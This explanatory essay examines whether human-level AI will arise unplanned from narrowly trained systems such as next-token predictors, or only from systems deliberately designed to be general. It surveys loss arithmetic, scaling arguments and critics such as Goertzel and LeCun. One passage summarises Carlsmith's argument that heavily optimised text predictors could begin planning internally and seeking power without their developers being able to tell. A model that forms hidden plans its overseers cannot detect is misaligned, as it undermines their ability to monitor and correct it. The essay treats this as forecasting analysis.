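# Will the first human-level AI grow out of systems built for narrow tasks?

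## What the question asks

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish narrow systems from general ones. A narrow system is built or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. A general system performs a wide range of tasks, including ones its makers never specifically built it for. Forecasts of advanced AI mostly concern a further stage, human-level AI, which matches people across most cognitive tasks. It is an open question whether the first human-level AI will grow out of a system that was designed for a narrow task but turned out to have much wider abilities than its makers expected. Some people hold that general ability arises unplanned from narrow training (the by-product view), some that it comes only from systems built to be general (the design view), and some that it adds up from many specialised systems (the accumulation view).

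### Narrow and general systems

The usual example of a narrow system is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Such programs play chess better than people but cannot apply the skill to anything else. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is a general system. It writes computer code, summarises documents and answers questions about law or chemistry without being rebuilt for each task.

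Other cases are harder to classify. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) lists it as narrow AI, alongside chess programs and image recognition. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt models of this kind to other jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact. They differ because Aguirre classifies the program by what DeepMind trained it to do, while Bengio and colleagues classify it by what other people can use it for.

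Aguirre also suggests defining narrow AI as AI whose scope is as predictable as that of ordinary software. On that definition, a system that surprised its makers with its breadth was never narrow, so the answer is "no" regardless of the evidence. The question can be forecast only if "narrow" describes how the makers built the system and leaves open what it turned out to be able to do.

### How a modern model is made

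Most of the argument today is about language models, whose training begins with a task that looks very narrow. According to *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers for many years typically trained a model for one specific task on a dataset tailored to that task. They started again for each new task. Developers of language models now start with pre-training, a long period of training on text of all kinds.

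In pre-training, the model works through an enormous body of text and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The model is a neural network, a mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to the next piece of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each point is the token that comes next.

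Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* explains the next two stages for beginners. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions with good responses. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model for good results instead of showing it the right answer. Human raters compare and score its responses, and the training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer.

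Next-token prediction is therefore a fair description of only the first stage of a chatbot's training. Aguirre points out that in reinforcement learning, thousands of people in effect reward the model for any of the many things it does, and it gets some of its generality from them. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier gains came largely from making models bigger, while recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing power when the model is used.

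### Four senses of "narrow"

A system can be narrow in its training objective, its data, its intended use or its makers' ambition, and these often come apart.

The training objective is the score that training is meant to improve. Next-token prediction is about as narrow as an objective can be, because it scores only the model's guess at the next token, but the data can be broad. A large collection of text contains recipes, proofs, court rulings and computer code, and Aguirre argues that a model must in effect learn to perform many of the tasks these texts involve to predict them well. A face-recognition system is narrow in both objective and data, since its makers score it on faces and show it little else.

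A product intended for one narrow use can run on a model with much broader abilities. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, built it on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and players found that with the right prompts they could use all of GPT-3's other abilities through the game. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) uses this case to show how hard it is to confine a broad model to one purpose.

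Aguirre notes that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with the specific goal of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common but vague name for AI at or above human level. AlphaFold, for example, had a narrow objective, data and use, but it came from DeepMind, whose stated mission is "to solve intelligence".

Much of the disagreement over whether language models are narrow comes from mixing these senses of the word. People who call the models narrow are thinking of the objective. Aguirre calls the label misleading because predicting text well takes so many different abilities, but that point is about the data and the result, so both sides can be right about the same model.

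### What counts as human level

Which system reaches human level first depends partly on how "human level" is defined, and researchers define it quite differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a lower threshold for one group of respondents to a 2019 survey, requiring machines to be "collectively" able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, excludes physical work but requires AI to be able to take over nearly all other work, including difficult projects lasting months, and do it as well as an expert would.

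AI would meet these definitions at different times. Software alone could satisfy METR's, but not the one from Grace and colleagues, because "every task" includes wiring a new house, which their respondents in 2023 thought was about 17 years away. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, separates human-level AI at any cost from human-level AI at human cost. A machine that did everything a person does for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level in the "any cost" sense but too expensive to replace anyone. Thousands of separate programs, each able to do only one job, could meet the 2019 definition because it says "collectively", so the accumulation view could come true without any general system existing.

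Expert forecasts are also sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 and asked them the question in two ways. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could fully automate every occupation by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years, but suspect that framing affected the answers. The forecasts are now out of date, but a gap that large is a reason to distrust any forecast of "human-level AI" that doesn't define the term.

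General ability also differs from human-level ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, which is a matter of degree, and they call "human-level" a shifting and vague standard. A system can be general for years while it remains worse than people at most of what it does. METR recounts that Google DeepMind researchers described chatbots in roughly this way in 2023, labeling them "Emerging AGI". AI Impacts observes that a machine at least as good as a person at every skill would be far better at many of them, so the first such machine would probably look superhuman.

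### What a "yes" would take

A full "yes" requires four things to be true together:

1. The makers built the system for a narrow purpose.
2. They did not design its breadth.
3. Informed people at the time did not expect that breadth.
4. The same line of systems (the original and the successors that keep its basic method) is the first to reach human level.

Deep Blue meets only the condition about purpose. IBM built it to play chess, and it never did anything else, so it had no breadth, planned or unexpected.

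ChatGPT has broad abilities, but it is doubtful whether it was built for a narrow purpose. Its first training objective was narrow, but OpenAI's aim was broad. The company's charter of April 2018, published more than four years before ChatGPT, described AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Whether OpenAI designed ChatGPT's breadth depends on the stage of training. By Aguirre's account, training GPT-4 to generate text accurately gave it many capabilities that its trainers did not predict or intend. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, however, are deliberate attempts to make a model useful at many things.

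The condition about expectations is easy to apply too loosely. A developer can be confident that a larger model will do more things without knowing which. Uuk and colleagues note that a model's creators may discover some of its abilities only when someone gives it a particular kind of input. Such surprises only weakly support a "yes", because everyone may still have expected a broad system. Surprise that the system was broad at all would be much stronger evidence.

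A system could also meet the criteria for purpose, design and surprise and still not be the first to reach human level, if a rival designed to be general got there sooner. "The same line" is imprecise too. Developers may keep next-token prediction but add so much other training, software and memory that prediction becomes a minor ingredient. At some point, whether the result still descends from a narrow system is a matter of judgment.

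### Its place in forecasting work

Forecasters have asked related questions more often than this one. AI Impacts' list of key questions, updated in December 2020, includes what early advanced AI systems will be like, what methods are likely to produce human-level AI, whether progress will be abrupt around human level, and whether to expect advance notice. If human-level AI grew out of narrow systems, that would be relevant to all four.

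Dafoe (2018) begins the technical part of *AI Governance*, a research agenda, by asking whether progress will be both rapid and broad. Dafoe reasons that if most of the important abilities arrived at once, studying their order would be of little use. The agenda lists several ways this could happen. One is that many tasks may depend on a common capability, so that achieving it unlocks all of them. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had already unlocked image recognition, translation, speech recognition and game playing in roughly this way.

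Other mechanisms on the list involve complements, which are inputs that achieve little without one another. Powered flight, for example, seems to have needed a good enough internal-combustion engine. Dafoe illustrates the idea with a function in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs:

f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z)

Suppose Y and Z are at 1 and X is at 0. Progress is then 0, and raising X to 1 lifts it to 1 in a single step, which Dafoe calls an unjammed bottleneck. If Z alone is at 1, it is an overhang, a reserve that has no effect until X and Y rise too. Data and spare computing power can both be overhangs. Dafoe's examples of data overhangs were digitised science textbooks "waiting to be read" and the wider internet. Advances in different fields of AI may also help one another. For example, better language understanding could make it cheaper to build datasets for other fields.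 Besides these complements, the agenda mentions AI that speeds up AI research, a radical increase in investment, and the low cost of running a system many times once someone has paid to develop it.

Of these factors, a common capability most strongly supports the idea of a narrow origin. If one underlying ability serves most tasks, a developer could reach it by working hard on a single task that needs it. Removing bottlenecks, using overhangs and increasing investment would speed up progress whatever the developers were aiming at. The data overhang does fit language models closely, though, because next-token prediction turned a vast store of text into training material. Dafoe also cites sceptics of rapid general progress, including the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and notes in their support that technological progress has tended to be gradual, piecemeal and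 uneven.

### What turns on the answer

The answer affects how much warning there would be. A company that sets out to build a general system usually says so, if only to attract staff and money. If general ability comes as a by-product, there is no such announcement, and the developer may not know what it has until somebody tests for it. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* contrasts two paths. On one, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces extremely advanced systems. On the other, AI drives growth across many sectors and people learn to handle it by trial and error. General ability that nobody planned could follow either path, since it can also grow slowly and in public over successive product releases. Warning also matters before AI reaches human level, because AI could have very large effects on society without reaching it, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone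 (2019) argue in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*.

The answer also matters for law, because a rule can depend on what a developer intends or on what a system can do. A 2022 draft of the European Union's AI Act relied on intent, defining a general-purpose system as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions". Read literally, this excludes a system that was intended for one task but can do many others. Uuk and colleagues collected alternative definitions that would include such a system. One of them covers systems that can do tasks for which they were not "intentionally and specifically trained". The draft definition was too broad in other ways. Uuk and colleagues thought it might cover methods as simple as linear regression, and in one survey 45% of EU start-ups said their products qualified.

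Uuk and colleagues then compared four tests for a general-purpose system: how many distinct tasks it can do, how well it does them, how easily it adapts to new ones, and whether new abilities emerge as it grows. A regulator can apply the first three to a finished system. Emergence is the closest to the by-product case and the hardest to put into a rule, because people can't always predict which systems will show it.

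## The case that general ability arises as a by-product of narrow training

People who hold the by-product view argue that some narrow tasks are so demanding that only a system with general ability could do them perfectly. They conclude that a developer who keeps improving a system at such a task will end up with general ability, even without aiming for it. Their main example is next-token prediction.

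### The scaling hypothesis

The best-known version of the argument is Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In the strong form of the hypothesis, developers only need to find a neural-network design that keeps working as it grows and then train ever larger versions on ever more data. Sophisticated behaviour emerges because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data at once. Branwen compares this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

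Branwen also describes a weak form, which he attributes to DeepMind as it was in 2020. On this view, scale also matters, but people still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, in effect rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time. That is close to the design view, so only the strong form belongs in this section.

The case for text prediction in particular starts from the observation that ordinary sentences rely on logic, cause and effect, history and the fact that objects continue to exist when nobody is looking at them. A model can avoid many errors by learning which words tend to occur together, but most of the errors that remain after that are ones that word patterns cannot fix.

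### What a lower loss pays for

Researchers call the quantity that training lowers the loss. For a text of N tokens, it is the average penalty per token:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | earlier text)

Here x_t is the token at position t, p is the probability the model assigned to that token given the earlier text, and Σ sums over all N positions. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, and halving a token's probability adds one bit to that token's loss.

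Branwen describes training as a descent through rough stages, measured in bits per character.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; it guesses at random |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur near one another |
| About 2 | Enough about word order for sentences to start making sense |
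| 1 to 2 | Enough about pronouns and genre to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a person doing the same task |

The figure for people is uncertain. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess the next character of a text and estimated 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character.

The early stages of training save several bits but produce nothing anyone would call intelligence, and the later savings are tiny. A model that always picks correctly between "he" and "she" beats one that picks at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, because the two words differ by a single letter and appear only occasionally. Remembering that a character died ten sentences ago saves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Branwen concludes that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that the smallest improvements in prediction demand the most understanding.

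Suppose, for example, that a text contains the line "17 × 24 = 408" and the model predicts the answer one digit at a time. If it can predict only that some digit comes next, it gives each of the ten digits a probability of one in ten. Its loss is then log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for each digit and about 10 bits for the whole answer.

Partial knowledge reduces the loss. Since 7 × 4 is 28, the answer must end in 8, and a model that has learned this rule has almost no loss on the last digit. If it can also estimate that the product is near 400, it can narrow the first digit to 3 or 4, which leaves a loss of about one bit on that digit. The total loss is now a little over 4 bits. Only the middle digit requires actual multiplication. A model that can multiply, and gives each correct digit a probability of 99%, has a total loss of about 0.04 bits.

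Training therefore gradually pushes the model towards learning to multiply, though nobody intended this. If one such line appeared in every million characters, learning to multiply would lower the average loss by only about 0.00001 bits per character, and a developer who watched only the average would probably miss the change.

The model could also save those bits by memorising answers. There are only 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another, and Branwen thinks a network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition. So lines like "17 × 24" do not by themselves force a model to learn multiplication. But there are 81 million ways to multiply one four-digit number by another, and no model has room for all of these along with the rest of the arithmetic on the internet. At some point, predicting the text with the general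 method takes less space than memorising the answers.

Facts and reasoning both lower a language model's loss by improving its predictions. Facts help with any text that relies on them, so a model that has learned the order of the American presidents will predict history books better. When no stored fact fits, such as in a new story where the reader has to work out who is deceiving whom, the model can predict better by reasoning.

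The pressure to generalise depends on varied data. For a single problem like the orbit of Pluto, Branwen thinks a model is unlikely to develop a general method, because a specific shortcut is easier. This fits experiments with video games, in which agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each level separately and got worse at other levels, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. The by-product view therefore applies only to systems that combine a narrow objective with broad data, which leaves out most chess programs and face-recognition systems.

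Branwen never found this reasoning convincing on its own, and compared it to a magic trick. A perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, but nothing guarantees that training will get close to perfection. Getting there might require more text than exists, or the model might keep learning facts forever without ever learning logic. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because its loss kept falling as forecast and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples. People have thus observed the link between loss and ability in particular models, but the mathematics does not guarantee it. Branwen writes "I don't know" about what a further 30% cut in loss would bring.

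### Skills that carry over

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a related argument in 2020 that isn't limited to text. He contrasts two approaches to building AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task, much as engineers had to design a separate device for each use of electricity. In the generalisation-based approach, the system can take on a new task with little or no training on it, because it reuses skills learned on other tasks. Ngo regards these approaches as the ends of a spectrum.

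Ngo expects the task-based approach to do very well where data are plentiful. It should produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. Running a company is harder to train for directly, because a chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the staff, competitors and governments, and on how all of these will change over decades. Nobody can simulate all of this well enough to train a system on it. There are also far too few chief executives to learn from, since reinforcement learning often needs billions of steps even for much simpler tasks. Ngo therefore expects the first AI that can do such a job to have learned the necessary skills on other tasks with more data.

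Ngo explained the reasoning further in a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. A system that works in one narrow domain can memorise rules of thumb, but that isn't enough for a system that has to handle many environments, long projects or very little data. Such a system has to "get more out of less". Ngo thinks AGI needs real reasoning, but that this reasoning may be a kind of pattern recognition, in which case developers might not have to build it in.

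Ngo's argument supports only part of the by-product view. Generalisation can start from a narrow task such as next-token prediction. But Ngo's own example is an agent that learns to follow instructions in a simulated world, which developers would build because they wanted general skills. In the interview with Filan, Ngo remarks that training algorithms, more than people, design modern systems. Ngo also calls it a very open question how much structure people will have to put in by hand.

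### Planning that nobody intended

Planning is a harder case than arithmetic, because it is less obvious why a system that predicts text would need to pursue objectives. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, nevertheless includes it among the abilities that could arise by accident. The report is about systems that make and carry out plans using a realistic picture of the world, including what they could do with more power. Carlsmith argues that if developers optimise a system hard enough to predict text, it could start planning internally even though they never expected it to, and they might not be able to tell. Planning is useful for so many purposes that it may turn up in any sufficiently optimised system. A sophisticated system might also work out strategically important facts from data that looked harmless to the people who supplied it.

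However, this is only one of Carlsmith's three reasons for expecting AI that plans. Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, arguing that people will want systems that plan because many of the tasks they want AI to do seem to require it. The third reason is that training a general planner and then fine-tuning it for each job may be the most efficient way to automate many different jobs. In both of these cases developers would build planners deliberately, so anyone who accepts Carlsmith's whole case should expect planning to come more from design than from accident.

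Carlsmith also raises a more general problem for the by-product view. People have often assumed that AI will need the same abilities humans use for a task, and they have often been wrong. Driving, for example, seems to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but the self-driving cars of 2021 had little of it. Similarly, a model might learn to predict text about physics without doing anything a physicist would recognise as physics. Branwen's side would reply that such shortcuts fail on rare cases, and that a model can't reach a low enough loss while relying on them. How low the loss must be is still an empirical question.

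### Evolution and the single algorithm

Evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence, and it seems to have done so as a by-product. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for surviving and having children, not for being good at physics, yet their descendants can do physics. Ngo makes a similar point about individuals, who spend their childhoods learning things quite unlike their adult work.

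AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers a bolder version of this argument. Humans achieve vastly more than other hominids, although little evolutionary time separates them, so some people expect a similar discontinuity in AI, with progress far ahead of the past trend. AI Impacts replies that evolution does not seem to have been selecting for the things humans are good at. It was selecting for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and it is unclear that humans are so far ahead by that standard. Selection for human-like success could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. AI Impacts also suggests that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to what groups can do with innovations such as language.

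The reply is that evolution is a poor guide to AI, even though human abilities were a by-product. Evolution did not select for the ability to do physics, whereas AI developers constantly test their systems for valuable abilities. When they find early signs of one, they are likely to train for it directly, and it then stops being a by-product.

The other supporting argument is that intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm, which would be an extreme case of the common capability that Dafoe describes. AI Impacts lists some reasons to suspect that such an algorithm exists. Intelligence evolved relatively quickly. The kinds of thinking people need to play Go may be most of what they need for a large class of other intellectual work. And deep learning may already be the algorithm, in which case it needs only hardware and some adjustment.

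AI Impacts considers the argument weak. Large discontinuities have been rare even though people have invented many simple things, so it would take a strong reason to expect one from intelligence. But general ability could arise as a by-product of narrow training without arriving suddenly. If developers already have the algorithm, ability could grow gradually as they buy more hardware. However, none of the reasons on the list comes close to showing that intelligence is simple, which weakens this part of the case for the by-product view.

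### The objection that lower loss may not bring better reasoning

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted most of Branwen's reasoning and still rejected the conclusion. The post divides the argument into four claims:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding computing power and data.
2. The loss could fall until the model has learned every pattern in text and only true randomness is left.
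3. A model that had learned every pattern would have a large fraction of all human abilities, since it could, for example, write a textbook on advanced mathematics.
4. Feasible reductions in loss make models smarter fast enough to matter.

Nostalgebraist disputed only the claim about speed. The abilities that people associate with AGI might appear only with the last reductions in loss, which are too small to measure. Developers might then need to scale up by a hundred factors of ten, instead of one, to reach them.

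The loss formula gives a reason to expect slow gains in any single ability. Raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by one bit, while raising it from 98% to 99% lowers it by only about 0.015 bits. Training therefore tends to improve a model where it is worst. Nostalgebraist expected larger models to spread their extra capacity thinly over every kind of text, from clickbait to physics papers, and to make fewer mistakes everywhere without becoming capable of anything fundamentally new. Nostalgebraist also distrusted the evidence that larger models were smarter, because researchers mostly tested them by writing prompts, and a larger model might score higher partly because it was better at guessing what the researcher wanted.

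The post predicted that future language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language and produce more text that sounded like abstract reasoning. But they would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and "little will come of it". Nostalgebraist wrote the post in July 2021 but no longer fully endorsed it when it was published that November.

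As a forecast about AI systems, this was wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models, which have been through pre-training only (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Abstract reasoning at that level came within five years of the post, after the loss had fallen by less than a quarter from GPT-3.5's level, and did not require the last small reduction in loss or a hundred factors of ten.

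The claim that loss would keep falling has also held up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's loss figures, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code that it kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the same figures as confirmation that pre-training has not levelled off.

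It is harder to say how much of the reasoning comes from lower loss. Nostalgebraist was writing about models that were simply larger, and developers have since changed much else. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI dates an acceleration in capabilities to a few months in which developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, and models began to reason step by step before answering. These changes came together, so their effects are hard to separate. One of Epoch AI's four measures, which used coding problems that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of setting. If so, some of the recent gains came in the areas developers were trying to improve, as the design view would predict.

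Pachocki argues that intelligence comes mostly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" it. Pachocki also reports that step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's loss, so the fall in loss must have come from somewhere else. That shows that the base models improved, but not how much of the mathematics they could have done without the later training. Nostalgebraist could therefore still be partly right about what scale achieves by itself.

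### What the view predicts

If general ability is a by-product of prediction, models with lower loss should be better at a wide range of tasks, including tasks they weren't trained to do. Training on one task should help with very different ones, especially when the data are varied. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning should mostly bring out abilities that pre-training has already created. A small amount of either should therefore have a large effect, and the same amount should achieve more on a base model with lower loss. Developers should seldom need to add separate components for planning or reasoning. The view is compatible with new abilities arriving either suddenly or gradually, since a model can learn even multiplication in steps.

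The case would be much weaker if a model's loss kept falling while its performance on unfamiliar problems stayed flat, or if new abilities appeared only where developers had trained for them.

Some developers may expect general ability even if it arises as a by-product of narrow training. Branwen described OpenAI in 2020 as a company betting that the scaling hypothesis was true, and such a company expects its models to become broad. The more developers believe in the by-product view, the less general ability will look like an accident when it arrives. The view could therefore be right about the mechanism while the answer to the forecasting question is still "no".

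Pachocki now expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace.

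## The case that general AI has to be designed as general

People who hold the design view doubt that general ability will emerge unplanned. They usually make a technical claim, that narrow designs lack parts that general intelligence needs, and a historical claim, that whoever builds human-level AI first will have been aiming at it. Either could be true without the other. A company could aim at general AI for years and finally get it from a method that nobody designed for the purpose. Engineers who wanted only a better office assistant could also end up building every part that general intelligence needs.

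### What narrow systems lack

Peter Voss, who runs the AI company Aigo.ai, makes the technical claim in *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI*, an essay on Towards Data Science. He says an AGI must learn in real time, sometimes from a single example. It must also reason, plan, remember, choose what to attend to, and monitor its own thinking, an ability called metacognition. A narrow system can do without most of this because its designers supply the intelligence. They study one well-defined problem, choose the data and architecture to suit it, and tune the result. Voss grants that this is usually the fastest and cheapest way to solve the problem.

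Voss argues that the features such a system lacks "can't just be 'bolted on'", because the parts of a general intelligence have to support one another and narrow systems use architectures and data formats that are mostly incompatible. He thinks development teams are unlikely to find the right design by accident, since few of them work from any theory of general intelligence. He accepts that the reverse is possible, since developers often turn a fairly general design into a narrow product.

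Voss was describing machine learning in which people select and label data for one application, and several of his reasons do not apply to language models. Pre-training text needs no labels, and the result is a single network instead of an assembly of mismatched modules. The lack of a theory may not matter much either, since evolution produced human intelligence without one. His point about learning still applies, because a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it does not learn from a day's work as a person does.

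### Language models as closed-scope systems

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) extends the technical claim to language models. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the term AGI, considers them narrow, although they often don't look it because they cover more tasks than any one person can. He prefers to call them "closed-scope", because their scope is a subset of the tasks that people have already illustrated on the internet and is limited by what people knew when developers collected the text. Human intelligence, he argues, is more open-ended, since people have worked out how to do many tasks now shown online that nobody had any idea how to do a hundred years ago.

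Goertzel's reasoning rests on what he calls the core AGI hypothesis, that creating AI with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating AI with a narrower scope. If so, continuing to improve a narrow system will produce a better narrow system rather than a general one.

He argues only that incrementally improving language models is not a practical route to human-level AGI with the computing power people can realistically obtain. He thinks this holds even if the language model is given a calculator or a similar tool, as long as it still does most of the work and coordinates the rest. But he thinks language models could be a significant part of a larger system that something else coordinates.

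Some of this is out of date. In 2023 Goertzel wrote that language models had a limited capacity for multi-step reasoning and lacked fundamental creativity. By 2026, according to Pachocki, OpenAI's models were producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Whether that refutes the closed-scope argument depends on what "scope" means. A new theorem is not on the internet, so the models have gone beyond a scope made up of known answers. They are still within a scope made up of kinds of task, because the internet is full of proofs. But a scope that includes new mathematics is a much weaker limit than the one Goertzel seemed to have in mind, and a system could do a great deal of human work within it.

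### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a different doubt, about whether early success shows any progress towards general intelligence. Borrowing a phrase from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, he accused AI researchers of the "first-step fallacy", which is to call an early success a first step and so assume that the route leads to general intelligence. Someone who climbs a hill has gone up, but can't conclude that more climbing will lead to the sky. There may be a serious problem further on that nobody has noticed.

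In *Superintelligence*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, Goertzel (2015) describes the public making this kind of inference. The success of application-specific programs had strengthened the public's impression that AGI might be near. People who heard that Goertzel worked on AGI used to tell him it was impossible, but by the time he wrote the essay, they were just as likely to ask whether Google had already built it.

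Dreyfus's argument weakens a system's successes as evidence of progress towards general ability, but it does not show that a narrow route fails. It also weakens some successes more than others. Deep Blue's victories were very poor evidence because they were all at chess. A language model's successes are better evidence because they already cover many kinds of work, although they still can't rule out an obstacle ahead.

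The design view is also vulnerable to this fallacy. In the 1960s, the researchers whom Dreyfus criticised were looking for the features, rules and representations that would make a machine intelligent, so they were trying to design intelligence directly rather than train narrow systems. A laboratory that builds a prototype with memory, planning and metacognition has likewise taken only a first step, and its designers may also have missed something.

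### Learning efficiency and world models

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize, objects to treating a wide range of skills as general intelligence. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what was built into a system, how much experience it has had and how hard the new tasks are. If two programs play a new game equally well, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, although a test of playing strength would not distinguish them. A developer can therefore use training data to add a great deal of skill without getting much closer to general intelligence.

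The same idea shapes the organisation's tests. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, and the organisation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, requires AI agents to adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments as they go. Chollet has also complained that OpenAI set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents this older remark as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models.

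Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks developers are training on the wrong material. In 2023 he called language models "an off-ramp" on the road to AGI. He later left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and founded AMI, a company that builds world models, which learn how the physical world behaves so that they can predict the results of an action. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports LeCun's argument that a small child learns more from watching the world than the largest chatbot can learn from all the text on the internet.

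LeCun repeated the argument in Seoul in October 2026, according to the Chinese news story *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026). He conceded that predicting the next word works very well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most real-world information is much harder to predict. His evidence was that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that can do a task without any training.

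Even if LeCun is right about this, language models could still reach human level under a definition like METR's, which leaves out physical work.

LeCun is also an awkward ally for the design view, because he rejects generality as a goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that human intelligence is not general either. People are good at what evolution prepared them for and poor at much else. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is weak at chess compared with a computer. The paper also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem. In addition, a system with limited resources has less to devote to each task as it takes on more of them.

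Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these. The dispute matters little for the forecasting question, because human-level AI only has to match people, however specialised they are.

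LeCun and his co-authors instead want a system that can learn to surpass people at anything important that people do, and can fill in where people have no ability. They recommend world models and self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the data themselves. Next-token prediction is also self-supervised learning, so LeCun differs from Branwen more over what a system should learn to predict than over whether to start with prediction. If a world model were the first to reach human level, its ability would also have grown out of a prediction task, though one its makers chose because they wanted an adaptable system.

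### What AI researchers thought in 2025

Fortune (2025) presented LeCun's doubts about scaling as the majority opinion among academics, citing a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research. Of these, 67% gave a university or similar institution as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a corporate research environment. About a fifth were students. 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

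Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body, so the 76% is probably a share of those who chose AGI, not of all 475 respondents. People with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to choose that topic.

The question's wording matters more than the sample. It was about scaling up existing methods, and developers have since done much more than that. A respondent could, without contradiction, answer "very unlikely" and still expect a language model with new kinds of training to reach human level. Another could reject scaling because many specialised systems seemed more promising, which is the accumulation view. The 76% therefore counts against the strong scaling hypothesis and only indirectly supports the design view.

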